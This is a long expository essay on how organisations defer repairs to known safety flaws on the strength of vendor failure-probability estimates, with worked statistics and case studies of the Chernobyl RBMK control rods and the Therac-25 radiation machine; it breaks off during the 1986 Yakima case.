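# Deferring fixes to known safety flaws on the strength of vendor risk estimates

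## How a low risk estimate becomes a reason to wait

Organisations that run hazardous equipment often learn of a safety flaw before it has hurt anyone. Fixing it immediately may mean shutting down a reactor, grounding aircraft or operating on patients a second time, and it is usually cheaper to wait some months for the next refuelling, overhaul or software release. If someone with technical standing estimates that the flaw is unlikely to cause harm before then, the organisation has a reason to wait. *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum, 2000) reports that when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learns that a plant falls short of a safety rule, it consults calculated accident probabilities and most often lets the owner wait until the next scheduled opportunity. The report is a critical study of those calculations by an engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

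A known flaw is a weakness in a design or safeguard that someone able to act on it has heard about. Deferral is the decision, explicit or by default, to keep operating without first repairing or inspecting the flaw. The vendor designed, built or supplied the system or a safety service for it. The operator runs the system and decides whether to keep it running. In AI, one company is often both. A sister installation is another plant, machine or model of the same or similar design, whose record serves as evidence about this one. The failure probability is the chance that the flaw causes a stated harm in a stated period or number of uses. An interim measure is a restriction, procedure or monitor used until the permanent repair. A decision threshold is a risk level, fixed beforehand, above which operation must stop or the repair must go ahead.

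### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a flaw causes failures in a machine at a steady average rate of r per year, and the operator waits T years to fix it. The chance of no failure during the wait is exp(−rT), so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−rT). When rT is small, this is almost exactly rT. For example, a rate of one in 1,000 a year and a wait of six months give a chance of about one in 2,000. If N machines share the flaw, the expected number of failures is NrT, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−NrT).

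The operator then compares the expected loss from waiting with the extra cost of acting now. In a hypothetical case, a company runs 200 machines with the same flaw, and a failure would cost $50 million, including injuries. Repairing the machines now would cost $10,000 more per machine than repairing them at the overhaul in six months, or $2 million in total.

| Failure rate per machine per year | Expected failures in the fleet before the overhaul | Expected loss from waiting | Cheaper course |
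|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | $5 million | Repair now |
| 1 in 2,500 | 0.04 | $2 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | $0.5 million | Wait |

At the highest of these rates, each machine has a one in 2,000 chance of failing before the overhaul, but the company has nearly a 10% chance of at least one failure. It is easy to compare the risk for one machine with the cost of fixing the whole fleet, which makes waiting look 200 times safer than it is. Repeated extensions hide risk in a similar way. If the company extends the wait nine times, each extension adds the same small risk, but over the five years the expected number of failures reaches one and the chance of at least one is about 63%.

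Interim measures can make waiting the less expensive option. If running the machines at lower pressure cut the rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 and cost $100,000, the expected cost of waiting would be $600,000, well below the price of immediate repair.

The decision depends on whether r is above or below one in 2,500, and estimates of the same risk can easily differ by a factor of ten. Lochbaum compared the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas with Callaway in Missouri, which share one set of blueprints. By the owners' estimates, a flood in the same electrical room was ten times more likely to damage the reactor core at Callaway, and a small pipe break was 20 times more likely to. Lochbaum attributed the gap to different methods and assumptions. In the first assessment of Watts Bar in Tennessee, an accident was about 13 times more likely than at its sister plant, Sequoyah. After recalculation,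 the ratio was two.

The formula also assumes that r stays constant. European guidance on how quickly to correct an aircraft defect makes the same assumption, according to *Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes*, a presentation on defects for which that assumption fails. Lochbaum found the assumption in nuclear assessments too. In 1998, an NRC training course taught managers that most such assessments assume constant failure rates and so leave out ageing. If a crack is growing, the last weeks of a deferral are more dangerous than the first, and an average failure rate from earlier years understates the risk in both. In software, r depends on what attackers choose to do and can rise sharply in a day.

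### What a clean record proves

Often the evidence for a low rate is that the event has not happened yet, here or at a sister installation. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) explained to surgeons how to estimate the highest risk consistent with such a record. If the risk per operation is p, the chance of n independent operations without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly 3/n once n exceeds about 30. They took this "rule of three" from the statistician Hanley and applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury. These records were still compatible with risks of between four in 1,000 and 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

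The same reasoning works for years of operation. A hundred years without a failure at a sister plant rule out, at the 95% confidence level, only failure rates above about 3% a year. A plant that fails once a century on average would still have a 37% chance of running for a hundred years without a failure. In the invented example, the company would need about 7,500 failure-free machine-years to rule out the break-even rate of one in 2,500, and its own fleet would take more than 37 years to accumulate them.

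The 3/n figure is a ceiling, however, and the true rate is probably well below it. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate, which gives 0.4% after a hundred trials with no events. They object that using the ceiling requires too much data and that combining several ceilings compounds the pessimism. In drug safety, where regulators require the rule, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* makes the related criticism that it can overstate the frequency of a side effect that no trial observed.

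These are fair points, but it is easy to read too much into the best estimate. Quigley and colleagues describe a hospital that changed its treatment of sepsis and then saw no preventable deaths in 50 patients. Their formula gives a risk of 0.8%, down from 1% before the change, and they read this as an improvement. But if the risk had stayed at 1%, there would still have been about a 60% chance of seeing no preventable deaths in 50 patients. The best estimate is the right figure for calculating expected loss, but the ceiling on the risk is needed to claim that it is safely below a decision threshold.

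Even the ceiling holds only under conditions that an operator has to establish. The sister installation must share the relevant part of the design and must have run under similar loads, at a similar age and with similar maintenance. Someone must also have been in a position to notice a failure. When a report finds zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. A plant that never inspects for cracks can report none even if it has them. Safeguards that act only in an emergency are harder still to assess, because only emergencies and tests show whether they work. A hundred years of operation with two emergencies and no tests provide only two trials.

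### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Where the record is too short, operators and vendors turn to calculation, and a calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the accident and A the proposition that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

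The analyst's report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose it claims a risk of one in a million, the analysis has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the probability of failure is 1% if it is wrong. The first term is just under one in a million and the second is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, so the total is about a hundred times the claimed risk. The effect is large only when the claimed risk is tiny. Ord and colleagues say that an error term of this kind might move an estimate of 10% to 10.001%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist's spoken figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at a particle collider, which is far smaller than any realistic chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind it.

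Ord and colleagues had only proxies for the frequency of error. One statistical model suggested that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny given to those in top-tier journals. Studies of hospitals imply dose errors in 1–2% of drug administrations, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed. None of these figures measures errors in engineering risk estimates, so the 1% in the example is only a reasonable placeholder.

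"Probing the Improbable" sorts errors in risk estimates into failures of theory, model and calculation. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo, in 1954, was a failure of the model. The designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of one lithium isotope, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. Lochbaum describes a case at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a risk analysis for the NRC assumed that workers would start restoring cooling as soon as the spent-fuel pool reached 125 °F. Engineers pointed out that the workers had no instruments that showed the temperature. The NRC kept the assumption, which by Lochbaum's account lowered the calculated probability by a factor of at least ten.

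Deferring a repair on the strength of a risk estimate is especially hard to justify when the flaw is a design error. In 1999 the NRC's director of research, Ashok Thadani, told the agency's chairman that plant risk assessments leave out design failures because a design problem is either present or not, rather than occurring at random. The existing assessment therefore assumed that a newly found design flaw did not exist, so finding one is a reason to trust the assessment less.

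The weak point of the argument is P(X | not A), the probability of a disaster if the safety case is flawed, because a flawed safety case can still reach a true conclusion. The safety case for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, took about 30 steps to show that the risk of one kind of catastrophe was below two in a billion a year. The machine had run for five years before two outside researchers, Tegmark and Bostrom, found a gap in the reasoning, and their corrected upper bound was even lower. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what value to give this term for such exotic disasters. Engineers can estimate it more easily for a cracked pipe or a faulty valve, because they can use data on how often similar flaws have caused failures.

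Doubt about an analysis could lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a million has almost no room to fall. No one can eliminate the chance of error, but Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument reduces it, and that a small remaining chance can be acceptable if the stakes allow. Some critics fear that this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. The reply is that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so *not* dropping it is just as suspect. *Probing the Improbable* admits that its own argument could be wrong, but holds that even with a 90% chance of that, a reader should still raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* with those about AI, discusses a similar worry called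 "Pascal's mugging", that a large enough threatened harm could justify any precaution. It finds the worry irrelevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

The correction can also change the decision in ordinary deferrals, which involve no such extremes. Suppose the vendor in the invented example puts the rate at one in 10,000 a year, which favours waiting. If there is a 5% chance that the vendor's analysis is wrong and the rate is actually one in 100, the average rate becomes about one in 1,700. The expected loss then rises from $0.5 million to about $3 million, which makes immediate repair cheaper.

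### Sound reasons to defer

Repairs can also hurt people. *Complications associated with implantable cardioverter-defibrillator replacement in response to device advisories* (2006) covers 17 Canadian centres, where 2,915 patients had recalled heart defibrillators and surgeons replaced 533 of the devices. Within months, 31 of the patients who had replacements (5.8%) had major complications that required another operation, and two died after surgery for infection. The centres reported three malfunctions linked to the recalls, none with clinical consequences. This comparison makes waiting look slightly safer than it is, because surgery causes harm at once whereas a faulty device can fail at any point in its remaining life, but the gap is wide.

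*Management of recalled pacemakers and implantable cardioverter-defibrillators* (2006) uses a decision model to estimate the failure rate above which replacing a recalled device is better than leaving it in place. For patients who depend on a pacemaker, replacement is better in most situations once the failure rate exceeds 0.3%. For most patients with defibrillators, the threshold is about 3%, or close to 1% if the operation is very safe or fatal arrhythmias are likely. Doctors compare these thresholds with the failure rate estimated in the recall notice, so the model's case for waiting is only as reliable as that estimate. Direct evidence is more limited, and for the leads that connect such devices to the heart, *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* found no study that compared preventive replacement with a wait-and-see approach.

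Shutting down reactors can also cause deaths. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan halted all its reactors, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) estimated that the higher prices led people to heat their homes less and caused at least 1,280 additional deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. They scaled this up to more than 4,500 deaths nationwide and compared it with a projected 130 deaths from the accident's radiation. That comparison leaves out any later accident that the halt may have prevented, and a national halt lasting years is weak evidence of what would happen if one plant stopped for a few weeks.

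The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can temporarily decline to enforce a licence condition when compliance would force a shutdown or an abrupt change of power with no corresponding safety benefit. Its guidance also covers severe weather, when the public needs the electricity. Industry has proposed using plant risk models to extend the time allowed for returning equipment to service, according to minutes of an NRC advisory committee. A model evaluation by NRC staff provides for these "risk-informed completion times".

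An operator with many flaws to fix has limited money and skilled labour, so some fixes have to wait. The danger is in judging each flaw as if it were the only one. Lochbaum (2015), in *Plato's Perspective on Nuclear Power Plant Problems*, gives two American examples. In 1996 the NRC began addressing the risk that debris would clog the emergency cooling pumps of 69 of the country's 104 reactors, but it accepted years of delay because a pipe break was unlikely. In 2001 it let reactors run for months with possible cracks in the nozzles on top of the reactor vessel, because emergency cooling would make up for a leak. Some reactors, including Davis-Besse in Ohio, had both problems, so each deferral relied on a protection that the other flaw had weakened. Lochbaum grants that either decision would have been sound if the other flaw had not existed.

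### Checking the estimate and stopping the machine

Independent verification is a check by a party that neither made the estimate nor gains from the deferral. The weakest form is recalculation, in which the checker repeats the sums with the same model and inputs. This would catch a unit error like the one that led to the loss of a NASA Mars spacecraft in 1999, but it would not have revealed the missing thermometers at Susquehanna. A fresh estimate, for which the checker chooses the model and gathers the data again, can also expose a bad assumption. However, it is often only partly independent. Staff at the FAA, the American aviation regulator, get safety data under *Order 8110.107B Chg 1* from the companies that hold the design and production approvals, so any gap in those data carries over into the FAA's own estimate.

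An inspection or test is the strongest check because it replaces part of the estimate with an observation. Someone opens the machine and looks for the crack, or runs the backup system to see whether it starts. The backup shutdown system in reactors designed by General Electric was highly reliable on paper, but Lochbaum reports that it did much worse in use. Ord and colleagues suggest a related test for events too rare to observe. If the analysis also predicts how often smaller mishaps should occur, one can compare that prediction with the number that did.

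An outside expert may show that a risk estimate is wrong but have no authority to stop operation, and a regulator with that authority may accept the vendor's number unexamined. When one body has the authority and also examines the estimate, a deferral can end without an accident. *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, a presentation critical of the NRC, describes a case in which the utility Duke asked for two more years to comply with a fire-protection standard. The NRC had a risk analysis and refused, because the added risk of core damage was about four times the maximum it would accept even at a plant with very low total risk. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, likewise denied GM's request to rule a defect in Takata airbag inflators inconsequential (*General Motors LLC, Denial of Consolidated Petition for Decision of Inconsequential Defect*, 2020).

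### The cases that come to light

Refusals of this sort and deferrals that end in an uneventful repair attract little notice. After an accident, though, investigators publish the memos in which someone called the failure unlikely. The best-documented deferrals are therefore disproportionately those that ended badly, and a reader who knows only those will think low risk estimates are less reliable than they are.

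Suppose operators defer 1,000 fixes, each deferral carrying a one-in-1,000 risk of an accident, and analysts estimate that risk correctly. The chance of at least one accident is about 63%. Investigators would then find a low estimate followed by a disaster, even though the estimate was correct. A run of 1,000 deferrals without an accident wouldn't confirm the estimates either, since it would exclude only an average risk above 0.3%. Investigators can still learn from an accident file how people arrived at an estimate, who examined it and what they could have found out at the time. To learn how often deferral goes wrong, someone would have to count all the deferrals, including those that ended without an accident at the next overhaul.

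## Soviet reactor control rods: a warning from a sister plant, 1983–1986

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, seconds after an operator pressed the button to shut it down. More than two years earlier, engineers had found that control rods of the type it used could speed up the chain reaction as they entered the core. The fullest account of the flaw is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also called INSAG-7, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In it, the agency's advisers revised their 1986 conclusions. It also includes the 1991 report of a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl.

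### A rod that could speed up the reaction

Chernobyl 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which graphite blocks surround about 1,700 tubes of fuel and boiling water. Operators slowed the chain reaction by lowering rods that absorb neutrons. Water also absorbs neutrons, though less strongly, so withdrawing a rod would have had less effect if water had filled its channel. The designers therefore attached a length of graphite, called a displacer, below the absorber to keep the water out.

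The core was 7 metres tall. Each control rod had an absorber 6.2 metres long and a graphite displacer 4.5 metres long. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the displacer sat in the middle of the core with about 1.2 metres of water above and below it. As the rod came down, the absorber replaced water at the top of the core and slowed the reaction there, while the graphite replaced water at the bottom and sped it up. If most of the power came from the bottom of the core, the graphite's effect was larger, and inserting the rod at first raised the power. Rods moved at 0.4 metres per second, so the graphite took about three seconds to push out the lower column of water. Full insertion took 18 seconds.

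Physicists describe such effects as changes in reactivity, which is positive when the chain reaction is growing and negative when it is shrinking. They often measure it in units of β, the fraction of neutrons that appear only after a delay. Above one β, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second.

In late 1983, engineers calibrated the rods during the start-up of the first reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, a more powerful version of the RBMK. A single manual control rod raised reactivity by up to 0.01β over its first 1.5 metres of travel. Four automatic rods, which had a shorter joint that put all the water below the graphite in a column 2.5 metres tall, raised it by 0.03β. Lowering 24 emergency rods also added 0.03β. Engineers had already measured slightly smaller effects from individual rods at Chernobyl 3 and 4.

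Each of these effects was small, but Chernobyl 4 had 211 rods. If 150 of them each added 0.01β at the same moment, the total would be 1.5β, enough for a runaway. If each instead added the average for the 24 emergency rods, the total would be only about 0.2β. Neither total is a prediction, because rods affect one another and the result depends on the state of the core. But the gap between them shows that the measurements were not enough to tell whether the flaw was minor or catastrophic. Shteynberg's commission concluded that the designers knew of the danger but never quantified its possible consequences.

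### The letter of 2 February 1984

NIKIET, the Moscow institute that designed the RBMK, described the measurements to the other plants in a letter of 2 February 1984. The letter is on NIKIET letterhead and signed by the institute's deputy head, Y. M. Cherkashov, although Forgotten Chernobyl, a website that published an English translation, attributes it to Ignalina's operators. The IAEA also lists a NIKIET letter of the same date, with the same proposed limits on withdrawing rods.

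Cherkashov sent copies to the heads of the Chernobyl, Kursk, Smolensk and Ignalina plants and to the Kurchatov Institute, the research centre that was the design's scientific manager. From then on, both the vendor and the operators knew of the flaw.

The letter explained the mechanism correctly and called it "a known phenomenon" on which decisions had already been made. Cherkashov added that reactivity had never risen when all the rods dropped together. In normal operation, up to a few dozen rods were already partway into the core, and as these moved further down, their absorbers outweighed the effect of the graphite elsewhere. He stressed that a rod raised reactivity only if it started from the very top and the power was skewed towards the bottom of the core.

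The reassurance therefore held only while enough rods were partly inserted or the power was not skewed downwards. Cherkashov did not give a failure probability, estimate how often both protections might be missing at once, or say how many full drops he was relying on. With that last number, a reader could have applied the 3/n rule, but the result would have covered only drops with many rods partly inserted, and the danger lay in drops with few or none partly inserted.

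As an interim measure, he proposed that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 rods in an RBMK-1000, the Chernobyl model, and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. For the permanent repair, NIKIET would study a longer joint between absorber and graphite, which would leave no water below the graphite. He also suggested making the core a metre shorter or returning to an earlier variant without graphite, which the designers had dropped because they had not tested it enough. He wrote that this work was under way but gave no dates.

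Shteynberg's commission found that a reactor could have complied with the 150-rod limit with an operating reactivity margin of only three to five rods. Operators used this margin to track how much control rod remained in the core, expressed as an equivalent number of fully inserted rods, and had to shut down if it fell to 15. The 150-rod limit would have reduced the number of rods pushing out water at once, but nobody had shown that the reduction was enough.

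### Who could have forced the repair

The Kurchatov Institute had given a blunter warning on 23 December 1983, six weeks before NIKIET's letter. It described an ordinary event in which one turbine switches off and the reactor drops to half power. The margin then shrinks, power becomes uneven along the core's height, and an emergency shutdown might add reactivity. The institute thought a more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods, redoing the accident analysis with the rods' measured behaviour, and limiting the number of fully withdrawn rods in the meantime. This was the closest anyone came to independent verification, although the institute had approved the safety report for Chernobyl's design.

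According to the commission, nobody carried out any of these proposals before the accident. Operating plants had made one minor repair before the letter, according to Cherkashov, by cutting the graphite off the automatic rods with the short joint. The IAEA likewise describes 12 automatic rods without displacers. For the other rods, the chief designer announced changes but did not make them, and the plants did not adopt the procedures he recommended. The IAEA's advisers concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten". Nobody seems to have deferred the repair to a set date, when someone would have had to justify any further delay.

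The regulator was not independent enough to insist on a fix. Until 1984 it was a division of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also ran NIKIET, and after that it still belonged to the state authorities responsible for building plants and generating electricity. Soviet rules required designers to list every departure from the safety standards and get the regulator's consent. The designers of Chernobyl 4 listed none, and the regulator approved the safety report in 1975. The commission later found many departures. The plants could not redesign the rods themselves, because they needed the designers' clearance for any important decision.

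Shteynberg told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that when economics and safety conflicted, economics always won. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear power so that it could export more oil and gas, and its factories could easily make parts for the RBMK. His explanation fits the choice of reactor better than the failure to adopt the 150-rod limit, which needed no new parts.

Operators at Chernobyl never learned the nature and causes of the November 1975 accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad. The accident damaged fuel and released radioactivity, and officials blamed it on a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. The following year, however, a ministry commission discussed the need for a faster shutdown system, and the Kurchatov Institute wanted an additional one.

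They could have learned that operators at Leningrad had let the margin fall well below 15 rods before the accident there. At least one RBMK had therefore already run with few of the partly inserted rods on which the reassurance in Cherkashov's 1984 letter depended. As at Davis-Besse in 2001, the record of a sister plant was a reason not to wait.

### How the conditions failed

On the night of the accident, Chernobyl's operators were preparing to test whether a turbine could briefly keep powering pumps after its steam supply stopped. Shortly after midnight, the reactor's power fell unexpectedly to about 30 megawatts of heat, 1% of full power. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, and the operators withdrew more control rods to compensate. They brought the power back up to 200 megawatts with almost all the rods at the top.

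A calculation after the accident put the margin at eight rods. The operators probably did not know this, because the computer needed 10 to 15 minutes to work out the margin. They also thought of the 15-rod limit as a rule for keeping the power evenly spread, and nobody had told them that an emergency shutdown might fail below that limit.

The first of the two protections in Cherkashov's letter was now missing. According to Soviet calculations made after the accident, an emergency shutdown with a margin of about 30 rods strongly reduced reactivity. With 15 rods, it removed less than one β in the first six seconds, and with seven, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

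The second protection failed in a way that the letter had not described. Just before the shutdown, the upper part of the core was producing more power than the lower part, so by Cherkashov's account the rods should not have raised reactivity. But xenon in the middle had almost divided the core into two reactors, one above the other. In the lower one, graphite replaced water while the absorbers were still far above. As the rods moved, they shifted the power downwards, creating the skew that made them dangerous.

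The operator pressed the button at 01:23:40, and alarms for high and fast-rising power came three seconds later. As the power rose, more water boiled. In an RBMK, steam absorbs fewer neutrons than the water it replaces, so the boiling raised the power further. Deputy chief engineer Anatoly Dyatlov, who was in the control room, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that he heard the first explosion six or seven seconds after the button was pressed and a second one moments later.

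The IAEA's advisers found that people in the industry had apparently believed such conditions would never occur. Shteynberg's commission described how they could have occurred without any operator error. If an automatic system cut a reactor from full power, with a permitted margin of 26 rods, to between 200 and 300 megawatts, xenon could bring the margin below 15 within about an hour. Shutting the reactor down could then repeat the events at Chernobyl. The operating rules allowed the reactor to stay at that power indefinitely. This scenario makes it hard to believe what Soviet officials told an international meeting in Vienna in 1986, that the accident came from an "extremely improbable combination" of rule violations.

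### The dispute over the rods' role

The IAEA's advisers called the reactivity that the rods added "probably a decisive contributory factor", but doubted that anyone would ever know for certain. Strong evidence for it came in 1986, when the Kurchatov Institute compared 13 possible causes, including sabotage, hydrogen explosions and failing pumps, with the recorded data and found that only the effect of the rods' graphite displacers fitted.

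In later calculations, the falling rods pushed the power into the lower part of the core, but the results differ on whether this was enough to destroy the fuel. In a model from the Kurchatov Institute and the Soviet institute for nuclear plant operation, it was. NIKIET calculated a smaller surge in 1990 and argued that something else must have contributed, such as steam reaching the pumps.

Shteynberg's commission rejected NIKIET's conclusion because its methods were not accurate enough to support it. In the rival model, varying the initial power density by 20% changed the number of fuel assemblies that reached the point of destruction from five to 40, and the commission thought that three or four could wreck the reactor. This sensitivity means the rival model cannot be treated as proof. NIKIET had designed the rods and had a reason to look for another cause. Shteynberg had worked at Chernobyl,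 so his commission was not entirely neutral either, but its case rests partly on calculations from institutes in the designers' own ministry.

Dyatlov, who had gone to prison for his part in the accident, went further and called the reactor's design the "sole reason" for it. The IAEA's advisers disagreed. They withdrew several of the 1986 accusations against the operators but still held that the operators had broken the rule on the reactivity margin and changed the test on the spot. They also thought that withdrawing the rods that far would have compromised the emergency shutdown even without the design flaw.

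New rods would have removed one possible cause of a runaway, the one that best fits the data from 26 April, but others would have remained. Extra steam raised the reactor's power, so a burst coolant pipe or a pump failure could also have started a runaway, and the commission cites calculations that a large leak could have caused an equally serious accident. The commission judged that the Kurchatov Institute's 1983 proposals might have prevented the 1986 accident.

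### The repair

Less than six weeks after the explosion, Soviet authorities announced the main changes to the remaining RBMKs. One was to reset the switches that limited how far a rod could rise. All rods except the short ones, which entered from below, then stayed at least 1.2 metres inside the core, leaving almost no water below the graphite. The authorities also raised the minimum margin from 15 rods to 30 and added fixed absorbers to the core. Engineers could have made the first two changes in 1984 without waiting for a new rod.

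The permanent repair took longer. In 1991, Shteynberg's commission wrote that the designers had removed the water columns but plants were still carrying out the wider programme. By November 1992, the IAEA's advisers had heard from Soviet sources that improved rods had replaced the old ones. Engineers also shortened full insertion from 18 seconds to 12 and installed a separate shutdown system of 24 fast rods. According to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, an industry body's guide to the design, tests at Ignalina and Leningrad in 1987–88 confirmed that the fast rods worked within 2.5 seconds. Engineers had proposed both a longer joint and a separate fast shutdown system before the accident.

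## Therac-25: the manufacturer's probabilities, 1983–1987

In 1983, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, calculated very precise failure probabilities for the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation. The designers of Chernobyl's control rods had given the plants none. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25s gave six patients massive overdoses. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, by the software researchers Leveson and Turner (1993). Nobody officially investigated the accidents, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to a later book, so the two relied on lawsuits, letters and the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

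### Safety checks in software

The Therac-25 had two modes. For tumours near the skin, magnets spread a beam of electrons over the treatment area. For deeper ones, the machine fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the dose. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray mode needed a beam about 100 times as strong. A computer-controlled turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path, and three microswitches monitored the turntable's position. If the strong beam came on without the filter in place, the patient received a dangerous dose.

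The previous model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, which are switches and circuits that block the beam when something is out of place, whatever the computer does. For the Therac-25, AECL moved many of these checks to software and decided not to duplicate all the hardware. It still obtained permission to sell the machine in the United States by declaring it equivalent to earlier ones, which spared it the FDA's rigorous testing, according to *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* (Huff, 2003). In 1984, 94% of new medical devices took this route.

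### The fault tree of 1983

AECL analysed the machine's safety in March 1983 with a fault tree, which starts from an accident, such as an overdose, and branches back through the events that could cause it. Where two events must both happen, an AND gate joins them, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. Two independent faults that each have a probability of one in 10,000 have a one in 100 million probability of occurring together. Where any one of several events is enough, an OR gate joins them, and the analyst adds their probabilities if they are small.

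AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, to the event "Computer selects wrong energy", and 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 250 million, to "Computer selects wrong mode". Leveson found no justification for either number in AECL's report. The first event was under an OR gate in the fault tree, where so small a number has almost no effect on the total. If the other causes of a wrong energy had added up to one in a million, for example, the computer would have contributed one part in 100,000 of the risk, and an engineer using the tree to find the machine's weak points would have looked at the other causes instead.

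AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any that remained out of the analysis. It assumed, correctly, that software does not wear out. It also assumed that the computer would make mistakes only because of faulty components or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. Huff thinks the two probabilities probably reflect such disturbances. If so, they might have been about right as estimates of how often noise would corrupt the computer's choice. They did not account for how often a badly written program would choose wrongly.

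The assumption about testing was doubtful too. AECL's 1983 report referred to extensive testing on a hardware simulator, but the company's quality assurance manager later testified that only a "small amount" of software testing had used one. He also told users that AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. *Therac-25 software development and design*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, adds that a single programmer wrote the software and left very little documentation.

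By the rule of three, even 2,700 hours without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one per 900 hours. If the figure for the wrong mode was a probability per treatment, AECL would have needed 750 million treatments without a failure to support it. The eleven Therac-25s that clinics installed, at 10,000 treatments a year each, would have taken nearly 7,000 years to deliver that many.

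The analysts also trusted the software because much of it had run for years in earlier machines without detectable errors. After two overdoses in Texas in 1986, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, found that the programming error that had caused them was also present in his Therac-20. The machine blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week, and he traced this to the error and to certain ways of editing the treatment settings. The error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because protective circuits kept the beam off, so the clean record that AECL had credited to the software was due to the hardware.

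### Hamilton and the five orders of magnitude

In July 1985, AECL learned that a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, had received an overdose. It sent an engineer and informed the American and Canadian regulators. As a reasonable interim measure, it also told all users to check the machine's settings by eye before each treatment. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault or find anything wrong with the microswitches on the turntable, but they concluded that one of the switches must have failed briefly. AECL redesigned that part of the hardware and modified the machines. Huff reports that it also told users they no longer needed the manual checks.

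In a letter to customers dated 16 September 1985, AECL claimed that its analysis of the hazard rate showed "an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Leveson and Turner, who could only guess at the number's origin, suggest that AECL took a typical failure probability for a microswitch, about one in 100,000, and combined it with the other interlocks through an AND gate. If an accident requires one more independent failure of that probability, it does become 100,000 times less likely.

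But the reduction by a factor of 10⁻⁵ applies only to accidents that begin with a switch. Let s be the share of the overdose risk that comes from other causes. After the modification, the remaining risk is s + (1 − s) × 10⁻⁵ of the original, so the machine as a whole can become at most 1/s times safer. If 1% of the risk came from software, the machine could become at most 100 times safer. AECL had left software errors out of its analysis and had not shown that a switch caused the one accident it was trying to explain.

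In the autumn of 1985, the known flaw was that the turntable might be in the wrong position, for reasons nobody had established, with no independent hardware to stop the beam. Several groups, including Canada's radiation protection authority, the CRPB, recommended a potentiometer, a sensor to monitor the turntable's position separately. This addressed the hazard regardless of what had gone wrong at Hamilton, so no one needed to see the software to make the recommendation or act on it. AECL did not announce a potentiometer to customers until February 1987. Treatment continued in the meantime, and four more patients received overdoses.

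AECL also knew of at least one software fault. Its quality control manager testified that a problem with the "cursor up" key had appeared at two clinics in early 1985 and again that summer. Both times, AECL thought it had fixed the problem. The key later played a part in the Texas overdoses, but Leveson and Turner see no way to determine whether the faults were related.

| Overdose | Explanation at first | Established later |
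|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Kennestone clinic, Georgia | No acknowledged malfunction | Overdose, acknowledged only after later accidents |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | Brief failure of a microswitch | No evidence that the switch had failed |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | "Cause unknown" | Overdose, recognised in early 1987 |
| 21 March 1986, Tyler, Texas | Electric shock | Overdose from a software error triggered by fast editing |
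| 11 April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Overdose | Same software error, found within days |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | Overdose | A second software error |

### An injury that the estimate ruled out

At Yakima, a woman developed parallel red stripes on her hip after treatment in December 1985. The staff ruled out a reaction to chemotherapy, which would not have produced stripes. They suspected the slotted trays used to shape the beam, but someone had already thrown them away. They X-rayed her heating pad and found that its wires did not match the pattern. On 31 January 1986 they wrote to AECL.

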